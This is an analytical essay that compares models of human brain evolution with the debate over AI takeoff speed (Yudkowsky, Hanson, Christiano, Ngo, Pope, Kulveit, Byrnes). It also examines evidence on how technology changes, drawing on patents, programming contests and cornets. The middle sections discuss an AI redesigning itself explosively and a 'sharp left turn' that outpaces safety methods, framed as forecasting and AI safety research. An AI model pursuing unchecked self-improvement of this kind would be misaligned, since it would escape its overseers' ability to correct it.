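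In the model, a mutation that puts more energy into a girl's brain gives her more skills. As an adult, she uses those skills to obtain more energy, some of which goes into follicles. Brain size and the number of follicles later in life are therefore genetically correlated, so selection for more follicles also enlarges the brain.

In this model, females with larger brains have more follicles because their brains help them get food. Most people would say that such a brain evolved because it was useful, whereas the word "by-product" suggests that it was useless, like the hens' extra weight. González-Forero also calculates "total selection", which counts these indirect effects. It mostly favored larger brains early on and turned slightly against them near the end.

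The absence of direct selection also follows from the assumptions. In the model, everyone has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and fertility is proportional to the number of follicles, so no other trait can directly affect the number of offspring. The 2018 paper also made reproduction depend only on reproductive tissue, so the result was already implicit there. If more skilled females were also better at escaping predators, there would be direct selection for skill.

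The two papers therefore disagree less about causes than their conclusions suggest. Both need a challenging ecology and slowly diminishing returns from learning, and in both, neither cooperation nor competition makes the human brain grow. In the later paper's reinterpretation, ecology and learning create the correlation between brain and follicles by changing which mutations raise fertility, but they do not change what selection acts on directly. The later paper also finds that, under the mixture of challenges that produces *Homo sapiens*, the brain may shrink away to nothing unless the ancestors already grow large bodies. With purely ecological challenges, small-bodied ancestors can evolve large brains too.

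### The case for simulating a unique event

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, argue that models like this can explain an event that happened only once. They call the method simulation-based inference. Researchers collect observations, build several models of mechanisms that could have produced them, and use statistics to select the models whose output best matches the observations. They can also run experiments on a model that are impossible with real ancestors, such as removing the ecological challenges to see whether the brain still grows. A run of the brain model once took three or four days and now takes about three or four minutes, which makes it practical to compare many versions.

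The brain model's developers mention that the same approach helped to discover the Higgs boson and to establish that people are warming the climate. The Higgs boson is a poor precedent for a unique event, because physicists found it by studying enormous numbers of collisions. Climate is a better precedent, as there is only one Earth, but climate models rest on physics that people can check in a laboratory. The brain model has a comparable basis for how much energy tissue uses, but not for how skill turns into food, which the developers describe with equations chosen for their plausible shape. This less secure part includes the returns from learning, one of the two factors that enlarge the brain.

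So far there is one model, which the researchers have compared with the evidence informally. It reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, but for each species they searched for the mixture of four challenges that fitted best. They could vary three proportions and choose between two learning curves to match only two numbers, so the fit is less impressive than it sounds. Even with this freedom, the model matched three small-brained relatives, *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo naledi* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, much less well. The model also produces a long childhood and an adolescence at roughly the right ages, but the researchers had adjusted several parameters by hand to fit human growth.

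The model has a mixed record on observations that were not used to fit it, which are a better test. It needs the more favorable learning curve only for *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and modern humans, which agrees with analyses of stone tools that date the beginnings of cumulative culture to about the time of these species. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* follows the fossils fairly well. The paths to Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach their final brain sizes much too early, if each step of the simulation lasts as long as the researchers assume. On the way to *Homo habilis*, the simulated brain swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams, which the researchers consider very unlikely.

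They also cite evidence that many genes active in the brain are active in reproductive organs too. This fits only loosely with the idea that brain size and fertility are genetically correlated. In the model, separate genes control the growth of each tissue, and the correlation arises because a better brain brings in more energy.

### Other models that fit

More than one model may reproduce the same data. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated 50 groups of individuals over 200,000 generations. In the model, a larger brain raises an individual's risk of dying but can hold more knowledge, which lowers that risk and increases the number of offspring. Individuals can work things out for themselves or learn from others. Under some conditions, knowledge builds up over the generations and favors larger brains, which allow still more knowledge to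 build up. In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) found a similar runaway process in a separate simulation.

In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, selection acts directly on knowledge, and the brain grows because it stores knowledge. The simulation reproduces, at least roughly, several correlations found among living primates, including the one Dunbar found between brain size and group size. Groups that know more can feed more members, and members of larger groups have more knowledge to learn from. The correlation can therefore appear even if nobody needs a big brain to keep track of companions, so it isn't decisive evidence for the social explanation.

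These models have not been tested against the same data. Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated brain sizes without units, so their results cannot be compared with the weight of a human brain, while the model of González-Forero and Gardner has no clear implications for other species. Both suggest that the brain grew large where learning continued to bring benefits. This gives the cultural explanation only limited support, because the researchers set those benefits by hand in one model and assumed from the start in the other that a bigger brain holds more useful knowledge.

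González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that different models may make the same predictions. This problem, called identifiability, also affects estimates of how fast species form. Their remedy is to have each model predict many things, since two models with the same predictions for adult brains may have different predictions for how children's brains grew. This should help, but few fossils show how the children of extinct species grew, and McElreath notes that there are few measurements even of how fast living people gain skills with age. A useful next step would be to let skill improve survival in the brain model and then refit it. If that version matched the fossils as well as the original did, the fossils would give no reason to prefer the by-product explanation over direct selection for skill.

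## A single historical case: the rise of human culture as a precedent for AI

Whatever made the human brain grow, humans became far more capable than their nearest relatives. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. The oldest known stone tools are more than 2.5 million years old, farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000. This was very fast by the standards of evolution, and people who forecast AI have asked whether machines will surpass us just as abruptly. They call the transition from roughly human ability to far greater ability a "takeoff".

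The rise of humans happened only once, so nobody can count how often such a rise is abrupt. A forecaster who wants to use it as a precedent for AI has to know what caused it and whether AI development shares that cause.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on a blog about how quickly AI would improve. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the exchange. One of Yudkowsky's arguments goes roughly like this:

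1. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently, share about 95 percent of their DNA and have brains with much the same anatomy.
2. Humans can nevertheless do vastly more than chimpanzees.
3. So a few changes to a mind can increase its abilities enormously.
4. AI may therefore reach a point where a few changes to its design do the same.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the gap "lightly suggests" such a threshold, because step 3 doesn't follow from the first two. Millions of years are enough for many adaptations, and the gap could have come from a cascade, in which each change led to the next and no single change was large. Farming, for example, led to surpluses, cities, full-time specialists and records of debts, and those records led to writing.

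Yudkowsky also saw that the forecast depends on what changed in our ancestors. If the human brain crossed a threshold by becoming able to model and control itself, an AI might cross the same one. If our ancestors merely became more curious and put their existing brains to new uses, he wrote, we should expect AI to be more effective at an early stage, with no sudden leap later.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues from the pace of brain evolution instead. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer. Brain size supports the same conclusion. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so when brains became more efficient, a smaller one could have done the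 same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, which means that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used.

Yudkowsky also argues from population genetics that the brain's evolution would have nearly stopped if improvements to it had come to bring only tiny advantages. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and in a population of N it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading to everyone and would take about 1,800 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, the chance is ten times smaller and the spread takes ten times longer.

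So steady outside pressure produced steady or accelerating gains. An AI that redesigns itself would replace that steady pressure with its own growing ability. The difference is like that between simple and compound interest. At 10 percent a year, $100 becomes $600 after 50 years if the owner sets the interest aside, and about $11,700 if they reinvest it. Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI would probably either stall early or improve explosively, with a narrow range of cases in between.

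He illustrates this narrow range with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The outcome depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. If k is 0.9994, a reaction that starts with 1,000 fissions is down to two or three after 10,000 rounds. If k is 1.0006, it has grown to about 400,000. A slight change in the reactor could therefore greatly change the outcome. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy, and the example isn't evidence that a self-improving AI would have a k above 1.

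The argument is weakest in the step from fitness to ability. If people mainly competed with each other, a slightly cleverer person could have many more children without being much better at anything else. Selection may also have shifted toward brains and away from other organs, as Yudkowsky grants. The gains would then have come from more selection on brains, and would be weaker evidence of how easily brains improve.

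He also considers the objection that humans owe most of their lead to a gain that can happen only once. Going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. If so, a better mind that starts with all of human knowledge cannot repeat the jump. Yudkowsky replies that printing brought great gains long after speech and writing, so other thresholds may lie ahead. This is a fair reply to the claim that all such gains are behind us. But printing improved how minds share knowledge without changing the minds themselves, so it gives little support to the idea that small changes *in a mind* bring abrupt gains.

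### Hanson's demand for tested abstractions

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was using the wrong kind of evidence. Anyone can invent a concept that seems to explain a distant or unique event, he argued, so we should test a new concept on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data, before applying it to unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky's ideas about cascades and thresholds had not passed such a test, whereas thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics. Hanson concluded that forecasts of AI should start from the concepts of growth economics.

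The past changes in growth Hanson had in mind were the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that the next change would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month, compared with about every fifteen years now. Like Yudkowsky, he expected very fast change. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else.

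He doubted this because of how innovations spread. Early humans could not pass a useful change in the brain to chimpanzees, because genes rarely cross between species, so the change could spread only as humans themselves did. Farming and industry also spread by imitation, so their inventors gained a much smaller lead. Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart's team, which tried to pull ahead by using its computer tools to build better ones. The team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968 but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

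Yudkowsky answered that AI systems would differ so much in design that an improvement to one would be little use to another and no use to a human brain. He was right about human brains, but most leading language models have since used variants of one design, the transformer, so developers can borrow from each other more easily than he expected.

He also asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before it appeared, and Hanson conceded that perhaps nobody could have. Yudkowsky had dramatized the problem in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue in which two observers who have only ever seen natural selection discuss the first talking hominids. The Skeptic finds it absurd that brains might design complex machines within centuries, and reasons that chimpanzees, with 95 percent of the same genes, will be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The dialogue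 is a good warning against dismissing something because it is unprecedented, but it doesn't show how likely such a thing is, as one reader pointed out and Yudkowsky accepted. He chose the case knowing how it ended, and a Skeptic would have been right about many other changes that came to nothing.

In 2013 Yudkowsky added an objection from economics. Economists had relied on a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when the US central bank tried to exploit it, people changed their expectations and the trade-off broke down. He argued that growth trends may likewise break down when the minds that produce them change. Forecasters also disagree about which past events to compare AI with. Hanson chose changes in economic growth, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and someone online chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come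 true.

I think this last objection is decisive against Hanson's numbers. The concepts of growth economics are well tested, but his forecast of a doubling time rests on a series of four events, one of which is the rise of humans. His point about how innovations spread is better supported, because it draws on many cases and on a known barrier.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans improved abruptly and denies that AI will do the same. His essay, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), became one of the main statements of the case for gradual progress. The argument about evolution can be put in four steps:

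1. Selection among the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans hardly favored technology, science or the accumulation of culture.
2. When selection neglects an ability, simple changes that would greatly improve it can remain unused for a long time. The ability may then rise abruptly once selection begins to favor it.
3. AI developers select for usefulness all along.
4. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise fairly smoothly.

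Christiano argues that evolution can select for fitness without selecting for culture, even though culture has made humans extremely fit, because evolution cannot look ahead. Culture is enormously useful to a large group over many generations, but an individual ape gains hardly anything by passing on what it knows.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended the argument with an example. Suppose a physicist who has never studied abstract algebra takes it up to understand relativity, and learns it much faster than most beginners. The physicist's skill at algebra jumps suddenly, but their skill at physics, which is what they were working on, does not.

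The citrate-eating bacteria give some support to Christiano's second step. They took fifteen years to appear under selection for growth on glucose, but only weeks when citrate was the main food left. The digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues are a reason for caution about the last step, because the hardest operation brought a sudden leap in speed even though simpler ones had been rewarded all along. Constant selection for usefulness makes an advance come sooner, but whether it comes smoothly also depends on how much the halfway stages are worth.

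### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) tests Christiano's reply by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more useful. He puts the probability of a yes at 50 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second, but stresses that these numbers are very rough.

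By a simple change, he meant one that moderate selection for culture could produce in about 100,000 years. Other animals may have so little culture because selection did not directly favor it. Ngo gave this explanation, the one that best fits Christiano's view, a 45 percent probability. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners may be deceived or fail to reciprocate. But Ngo points out that many kinds of altruism have overcome similar problems, often by starting among relatives.

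He put 40 percent on the explanation that culture isn't worth much to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, and 15 percent on the explanation that culture is too complex for an animal to acquire before then. Either explanation would make abrupt progress in AI more likely, because a system might gain a great deal as soon as its other abilities were good enough.

The argument that culture was of little use at first rests partly on simulations of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, it takes about 10 attempts on average for someone to get it wrong. At 95 percent it takes 20, and at 99 percent it takes 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase how much knowledge builds up. One reader objected that skills vary in difficulty, so a population might acquire them one by one instead of all at once. Ngo agreed that the argument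 was not conclusive, but thought accurate copying would matter even more for skills that build on each other.

On the question about developers, Ngo notes that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while people overlook an idea, the idea may bring a bigger jump when somebody tries it. Developers may also be unable to measure the abilities they want. They would then train AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope other abilities follow, which would be much closer to what evolution did.

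Another reader calculated from Ngo's numbers that Christiano had only about a 15 percent chance of being right if he needed a yes to both questions. But the calculation treats the two answers as independent, and Ngo thinks they are closely connected. Christiano also may not need a yes to the first question, since Shah thought that simple changes with large effects were, if anything, a reason to expect fast progress. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

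He ended up with a thought experiment that isolates the disagreement better than the two questions do. In it, people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilization. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in our own history, while Ngo leaned slightly toward expecting about the same. Nobody can run this experiment, and bacteria and yeast are too different from culture for the evidence from them to predict the result.

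### Pope's bottleneck

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope proposes that the human jump happened because people became able to pass a fair amount of knowledge to their children, so learning began to add up across generations. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which some people fear would outpace safety methods.) Most of what other animals learn dies with them, and only their genes carry improvements forward.

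Pope estimates how much faster this made progress. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The estimate assumes that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection on a whole species, and nobody has measured either. If only one part in 10 million survived, the factor would be about 120. Culture clearly changes faster than genes, but the size of the factor depends on the assumptions.

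Pope then argues that AI development lacks this bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into a few large training runs, rather than training a system for billions of steps, deleting it and carrying over only a slight adjustment to the next one. They usually do train a new model from scratch, but each one uses far more computing power than the last. If it uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth of what the new one does, so even reusing all that work perfectly would not help much. Pope concludes that AI has no such bottleneck whose removal could cause a jump, so the human case is no evidence that one is coming.

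He compares citing evolution here to worrying that your car will explode because another company's cars did, when that company used landmines as hubcaps. He is right that if we know what caused the earlier outcome, and AI doesn't share that cause, the precedent is no evidence about AI.

Pope thinks fast progress is still possible, for reasons unrelated to evolution. AI systems could help develop better AI, or seek out new data to learn from. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and easier to study in advance because early forms of both already exist.

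AI developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. One reader asked whether this brings back a brief inner process that does much of the learning and then disappears. Another replied that training can adjust a model according to the content of its reasoning, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. That difference is important, but only to the extent that developers train on what a system has learned in use.

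### Kulveit's answer

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thought the essay was misleading about evolution and replied with *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). He disputes the premise that we know why humans pulled ahead, but not Pope's logic.

Animals had ways around the bottleneck long before humans existed. Parents teach their young, or the young imitate them. Mothers pass on useful microbes and affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in some regions of the monkey brain. Given that so many ways of passing things on had already evolved,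 it is odd that an enormous benefit of this kind should have gone unused.

One reader objected that without language none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. This is a good objection, because a young beaver learns nothing about medicine from a dam, and counting a monkey's mirror neurons doesn't measure how much it learns by watching. But the objection also changes Pope's explanation. Kulveit replied that language is the sort of innovation that could appear suddenly and make many others possible.

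On his alternative account, our ancestors already passed on about as much as was worth the effort, until some other change made it worth passing on more. That change may have been in culture itself, if ideas began to spread to more than one new person for each person who held them. Ideas would then have evolved on their own, much faster than genes, and led to the use of fire, symbolic language and the division of labor. People would have become better at learning because there was more to learn.

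These accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at people today. Genes have kept evolving for some ten thousand generations in a world that culture had already changed, and this later selection hides whatever started the process. Human children are far better than young chimpanzees at absorbing knowledge, but that doesn't show the ability came first.

Kulveit illustrates the mistake with dogs. Chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but people bred most of these traits into dogs after the two lineages had begun to separate. It would be wrong to infer from the difference that the wolves from which chihuahuas descend had a great store of unused loyalty, and that releasing it produced the chihuahua. A trait in which humans now stand out may likewise be a result of the change and not its cause.

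He also imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats a certain 128-bit string exactly can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. The string is about as long as 16 typed letters, so any animal that can copy a short song has enough capacity for it. But the animal would have to find the right string among more than 10³⁸ possible ones, and getting 127 bits right brings no benefit. The jump would be very sudden, and it would come from stumbling on that string, not from a change in how much one generation can pass to the next.

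Nobody thinks that culture began with a spell, but if real history was even partly like this, AI might also find a particular idea or way of working together that brings a sudden gain, even if it doesn't have Pope's bottleneck. Kulveit also doubts that AI is free of the bottleneck. When he wrote, something new that a user explained to GPT-4 did not carry over to a new chat.

It isn't even clear when the jump took place. Another reader pointed out that early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately more successful than other humans of the time, and that a better candidate is the beginning of farming, which happened independently in about six places. Because the people in those places had long been separated, a warmer climate or a slow build-up of knowledge would explain it better than a lucky mutation.

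Kulveit's answer refutes Pope's claim that evolution provides *no* evidence, but it doesn't show that the human case is good evidence for a jump in AI. Kulveit himself is skeptical of people who draw strong conclusions from the human case. Uncertainty about what caused the human jump weakens Yudkowsky's inference as much as Pope's.

### Byrnes on what corresponds to evolution

So far everyone has let evolution stand for the process that produces AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks this is the wrong match. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The comparison with evolution, as he defines it, assumes that an automatic search finds the AGI, that the search does most of the design work, and that the AGI can then think and learn without further help from the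 search. Byrnes expects that at least one of these will turn out false. He proposes a different comparison:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Engineers write AI code, whereas the genome evolved. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding generations of them. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks this makes sense because automatic search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so they suit human designers.

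If he is right, the pace of human evolution is no guide to the pace of AI, which will depend on how quickly engineers have ideas and test them. AI also avoids an obstacle that early humans faced. They had no reason to start sharing ideas or listening to them, because each was useful only if someone else was already doing the other. An AI can start with a whole culture's worth of text.

The case is less clear for language models. Byrnes acknowledged that the early model GPT-3 could in a sense learn from the text in its prompt, and that an automatic search produced this ability. He did not think this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Language models have since become far more capable, so it is harder than it was in 2021 to separate the work of engineers from that of automatic search. Still, people chose the design and the training data, and nothing in the evolution of the brain corresponds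 to that.

### Measuring whether AI speeds itself up

AI systems now do part of the engineers' work, which is the first of Pope's two routes to fast progress. Forecasters can directly measure how much of that work AI does, without settling how human culture arose.

The effect depends heavily on how much of the work still needs people. If AI did a tenth of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go only about 1.11 times as fast. If AI did nine tenths instantly, research would go ten times as fast. These figures are rough, because AI can also speed up the work that people steer, and some experiments take a long time however quickly anyone writes the code.

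Progress could also stay steady while AI does much of the work, if each advance is harder than the last. Yudkowsky made a similar point about computer chips in 2013, when he argued that a steady trend reflects both the difficulty of the problems and the ability of the people solving them. A steady rise in AI's abilities would therefore not prove that AI contributes nothing to its own development, and a faster rise might come only from more computing power or more researchers. Faster progress from the same growth in computing power and staff would be a much clearer sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

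## Records and experiments: how technology changes

Studying whether technology changes the way living things do involves much less guesswork than forecasting AI from the rise of humans, which depends on events hundreds of thousands of years ago. Collectors keep old instruments, the US Patent Office has two centuries of files, and software developers publish dated copies of their work. Researchers can also ask people to improve something and watch how they do it. With this evidence, they can test separately whether variation, inheritance and selection work in technology as they do in biology.

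### New inventions from old parts

In animals, mutation creates new variants of genes, and sex reshuffles them within a species. In technology, recombination means making a new design by joining parts of existing ones, which can come from unrelated lineages. The incandescent light bulb, for instance, combined an electric current, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb.

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how much of invention works this way. Examiners at the Patent Office label each patent with one or more technology codes that describe what is new about it. Code 505/160, for example, stands for using superconductors above 30 kelvin to measure or test something. The codes, about 161,000 in all, are grouped into 474 broad classes. When the office adds a code, it also applies it to older patents,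 so one set of codes covers the whole period.

The researchers counted patents, codes and combinations of codes. Suppose an office has granted five patents, labeled A, AB, AB, CDE and E. These patents use five different codes and four different combinations, because two of the patents share AB.

Of the real patents, 77 percent have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12 percent now. For almost two hundred years, the number of combinations has grown in proportion to the number of patents. About 60 percent of new patents contain a combination that no earlier patent had, and the rest reuse an old one. New codes were common at first but became much rarer after about 1870, so inventors have since worked mostly with parts that already existed.

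They are in no danger of running out of combinations. The number of ways to choose m codes out of T is

T! / (m! × (T − m)!).

The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs and nearly 700 trillion sets of three. Most of these combinations would be useless, and Youn and colleagues give exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes as examples. They see a parallel in biology, where only a small part of the possible combinations of genes exists. They also suggest that any process that combines parts can keep producing new things from an almost fixed stock once that stock is large enough, and cite Andreas Wagner and William Rosen, who wrote in 2014 about the supposed wall between biological and technological innovation.

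Technology differs from biology in how dissimilar the combined parts can be. An animal gets nearly all its genes from two parents of the same species, whereas many patents combine parts from different classes of technology. Youn and colleagues call a patent's combination of technology codes narrow if all the codes belong to one class. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes were narrow. That share fell to about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War and has since returned to about half.

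Some of these numbers depend on how examiners work. With so many codes to choose from, two examiners may code similar inventions slightly differently, which would count as a new combination. New codes may also look rarer than they are, because the newest techniques may not have codes yet. The figures for narrow combinations depend less on examiners' choices, since an examiner is less likely to hesitate between two broad classes than between two similar codes.

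### Tweaks and leaps

Patents record few of the attempts that failed. The programming contests that the software company MathWorks ran from 1998 to 2012 left a fuller record. Each lasted a week and set a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so a better answer was always possible. The winner received little more than a T-shirt and the respect of the other contestants. Anyone could submit a program, and once it was scored, everyone else could read and copy it, although the later contests began with a stage in which people could see only their own work.

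In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018), Miu, Gulley and colleagues studied 47,967 programs from 19 of these contests. They treat each contest as a small example of cumulative culture, in which knowledge and techniques improve over generations because people build on what they learned from others. By the end of a contest, the best program scored on average 40 times better than the first.

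The researchers scored how similar each program was to the leading program at the time it was submitted, from 0 (no shared code) to 1 (identical code). Half of all programs scored above 0.9, because contestants usually copied the leading program and made a small change, or "tweak". Occasionally someone submitted a very different program, which the researchers call a "leap".

Contestants submitted two or three tweaks for every leap, but 16 tweaks took the lead for every leap that did. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But leaps that took the lead improved the score about eleven times as much on average. These figures imply that tweaks produced roughly three fifths of the total improvement and leaps the rest.

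Large mutations are also riskier than small ones, since a big random change to a working organism usually does harm. The programmers' leaps were not random, because they had thought about the problem, yet most still failed. This supports Mokyr's view that inventors search deliberately but imprecisely, and weakens Penrose's objection to treating innovations like chance mutations. The true failure rate may be even higher, because contestants could have tested ideas on their own computers and submitted only the promising ones.

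Foresight still made a great difference. If someone replaced most of a program's lines at random, it would almost certainly not run, let alone take the lead. Some leaps succeeded, which shows that people can make large changes in one step. Blind mutation would have to reach the same changes through many smaller ones, each useful in itself, if it could reach them at all.

Recombination was common in the contests too. In nine out of ten programs, contestants copied directly from at most five recent programs. Those programs contained lines copied from earlier ones, so the lines in an average program came from 49 different originals. The programs that took the lead contained lines first written by an average of 19 people. So a contestant could benefit from many people's ideas without reading most of their work.

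This copying made the programs more alike as a contest went on. Miu and colleagues warn that people may keep refining a mediocre approach because so much work has gone into it. They also note that every contest had a single, fixed goal. Outside such contests, an invention can make new uses possible, which may be why technology as a whole has become more varied.

A follow-up by Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, found that progress came mainly from contestants willing both to copy and to take risks. Habitual copiers and pure innovators contributed less.

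### How much inventors need to understand

If people can improve a tool just by copying whatever works, their foresight matters less and technological change is more like natural selection. In 2019, Derex and colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolls down a sloping track. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) describe that experiment, a partial replication by Osiurak and colleagues, and a third version of their own.

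The wheel has four spokes, each with a weight that participants can set to any of 12 positions. They try to make the wheel cover one meter as quickly as possible. It gains speed more easily if the weights are near the hub, and it gets an extra push at the start if it is off balance in the right direction. Each person has five tries and then passes on the last two settings, with their results, to the next person in a chain of five. Everyone also takes a test in which they have to pick the faster wheel in each of ten pairs.

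Derex and colleagues found that the wheels became faster along the chains, but people's scores on the test of understanding did not improve. They concluded that early humans could have developed bows, shelters and boats through small improvements over many generations, without understanding why these worked. Understanding did not improve even when people passed on written theories as well as settings. Some of the theories were inaccurate, and inheriting a theory could discourage people from exploring for themselves.

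Osiurak and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their version of the experiment. Their participants came to understand the wheel better by working with it, even when they inherited nothing from others. The researchers argue that cumulative culture depends on technical reasoning, the ability to work out, often without words, how physical objects behave and to apply that understanding in new situations.

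The third version had 90 participants in 18 chains. Test scores were again unrelated to wheel speed, but people who built faster wheels also wrote better theories. Högberg and colleagues think the original test was flawed because the experiment trained people to build wheels and then tested whether they could compare them.

This is a reasonable criticism of the test, but the theories aren't clear evidence of understanding either. Participants had read their predecessor's theory and may have repeated parts of it. Speeds and theories both improved along the chains, so they could be correlated even if understanding didn't make the wheels faster.

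The task was also too easy to show how much understanding helps. There are only 12⁴, or 20,736, possible settings, and similar settings probably give similar speeds. Someone who changed the weights a little at a time and kept whatever worked could do well without any theory. In all three experiments, the fourth person in the chain already came close to the highest possible speed. Participants also worked only through a computer screen, and many were surprised to learn there was a real wheel in front of them.

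Both sides may be partly right. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, cumulative improvement requires only that people selectively copy successful solutions. But reasoning may speed up improvement or let people solve harder problems. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, participants had to plan something they had never made before, and the researchers thought their success depended on reasoning about cause and effect.

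Understanding how a technology works is probably most useful when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses people who prepare manioc, a starchy root, by a traditional method whose steps they cannot explain. The method works as long as they have the same plants and tools. If these change, it helps to know which steps matter and why. Natural selection works without such knowledge, so a species in a new environment must rely on the variants it already has or wait for new ones. A forecast based on biology is therefore likely to underestimate how quickly engineers who understand a technology well adapt to a change.

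### Cornets that copied each other

Inheritance affects the shape of a family tree. Animal lineages split repeatedly and hardly ever rejoin. Niles Eldredge had proposed with Gould that species usually stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts. He owned hundreds of cornets, which are smaller relatives of the trumpet, and wondered whether the same was true of them.

*Cornets* (2013) recounts how Eldredge first drew a tree of 36 cornets based on 17 features. It looked more like a bush, because the same features appeared in many lineages in quick succession. He attributed this to makers copying each other. In 2007, he and Ilya Tëmkin published a new analysis of 39 cornets, which they drew as a network instead of a tree.

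They first computed a tree that grouped the cornets by similarity. They also looked for the trees that needed the fewest changes to explain the cornets' features, and used a program that adds links between branches to account for similarities that don't fit a tree. They drew these links on the first tree and kept only those that at least one feature supported in the trees with the fewest changes. The remaining links suggest where a design crossed from one lineage to another.

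The bell, the flared end of the tube, is an example of such a crossing. It was originally to the right of the valves. Around 1855, the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved it to the left, which made the cornet easier to hold. Other makers copied the change, and in the 1860s some added it to their cheaper cornets, which still had an older type of valve. A useful mutation in one species of mammal could not spread like this to its competitors, or to relatives that had kept more primitive features.

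Cornet designs can also come back. Cornets with a deep bend in the tube, called a shepherd's crook, dominated the second half of the nineteenth century, nearly disappeared around 1900, and are now popular again. Makers could revive the design because old instruments, catalogs and patent drawings had survived. Extinct animals such as the passenger pigeon, whose last known member died in 1914, have not returned in this way.

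Some new parts are not modifications of older ones. In the late 1830s, François Périnet invented a valve that did the same job as the existing Stölzel valve but routed the air differently. Species also evolve separate solutions to the same problem, such as the wings of birds and bats, but each wing developed from a limb that the animal's ancestors already had.

The cornet network alone is not very strong evidence. It covers only 39 instruments, and *Cornets* says that others probably could not repeat the method, which combined several analyses in an unusual way. The conclusion that designs crossed between lineages is better supported, because it also rests on what historians know about who copied whom.

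Gray, Greenhill and Ross point out that biological evolution, like cultural evolution, is often far from tree-like. Bacteria take up genes from distant relatives, and different species of rose can hybridize. A little borrowing may not matter much, though. *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* simulated languages that borrowed from each other and found that realistic amounts of borrowing hardly affected the shape of the reconstructed trees, although the estimated dates of the splits tended to be too recent.

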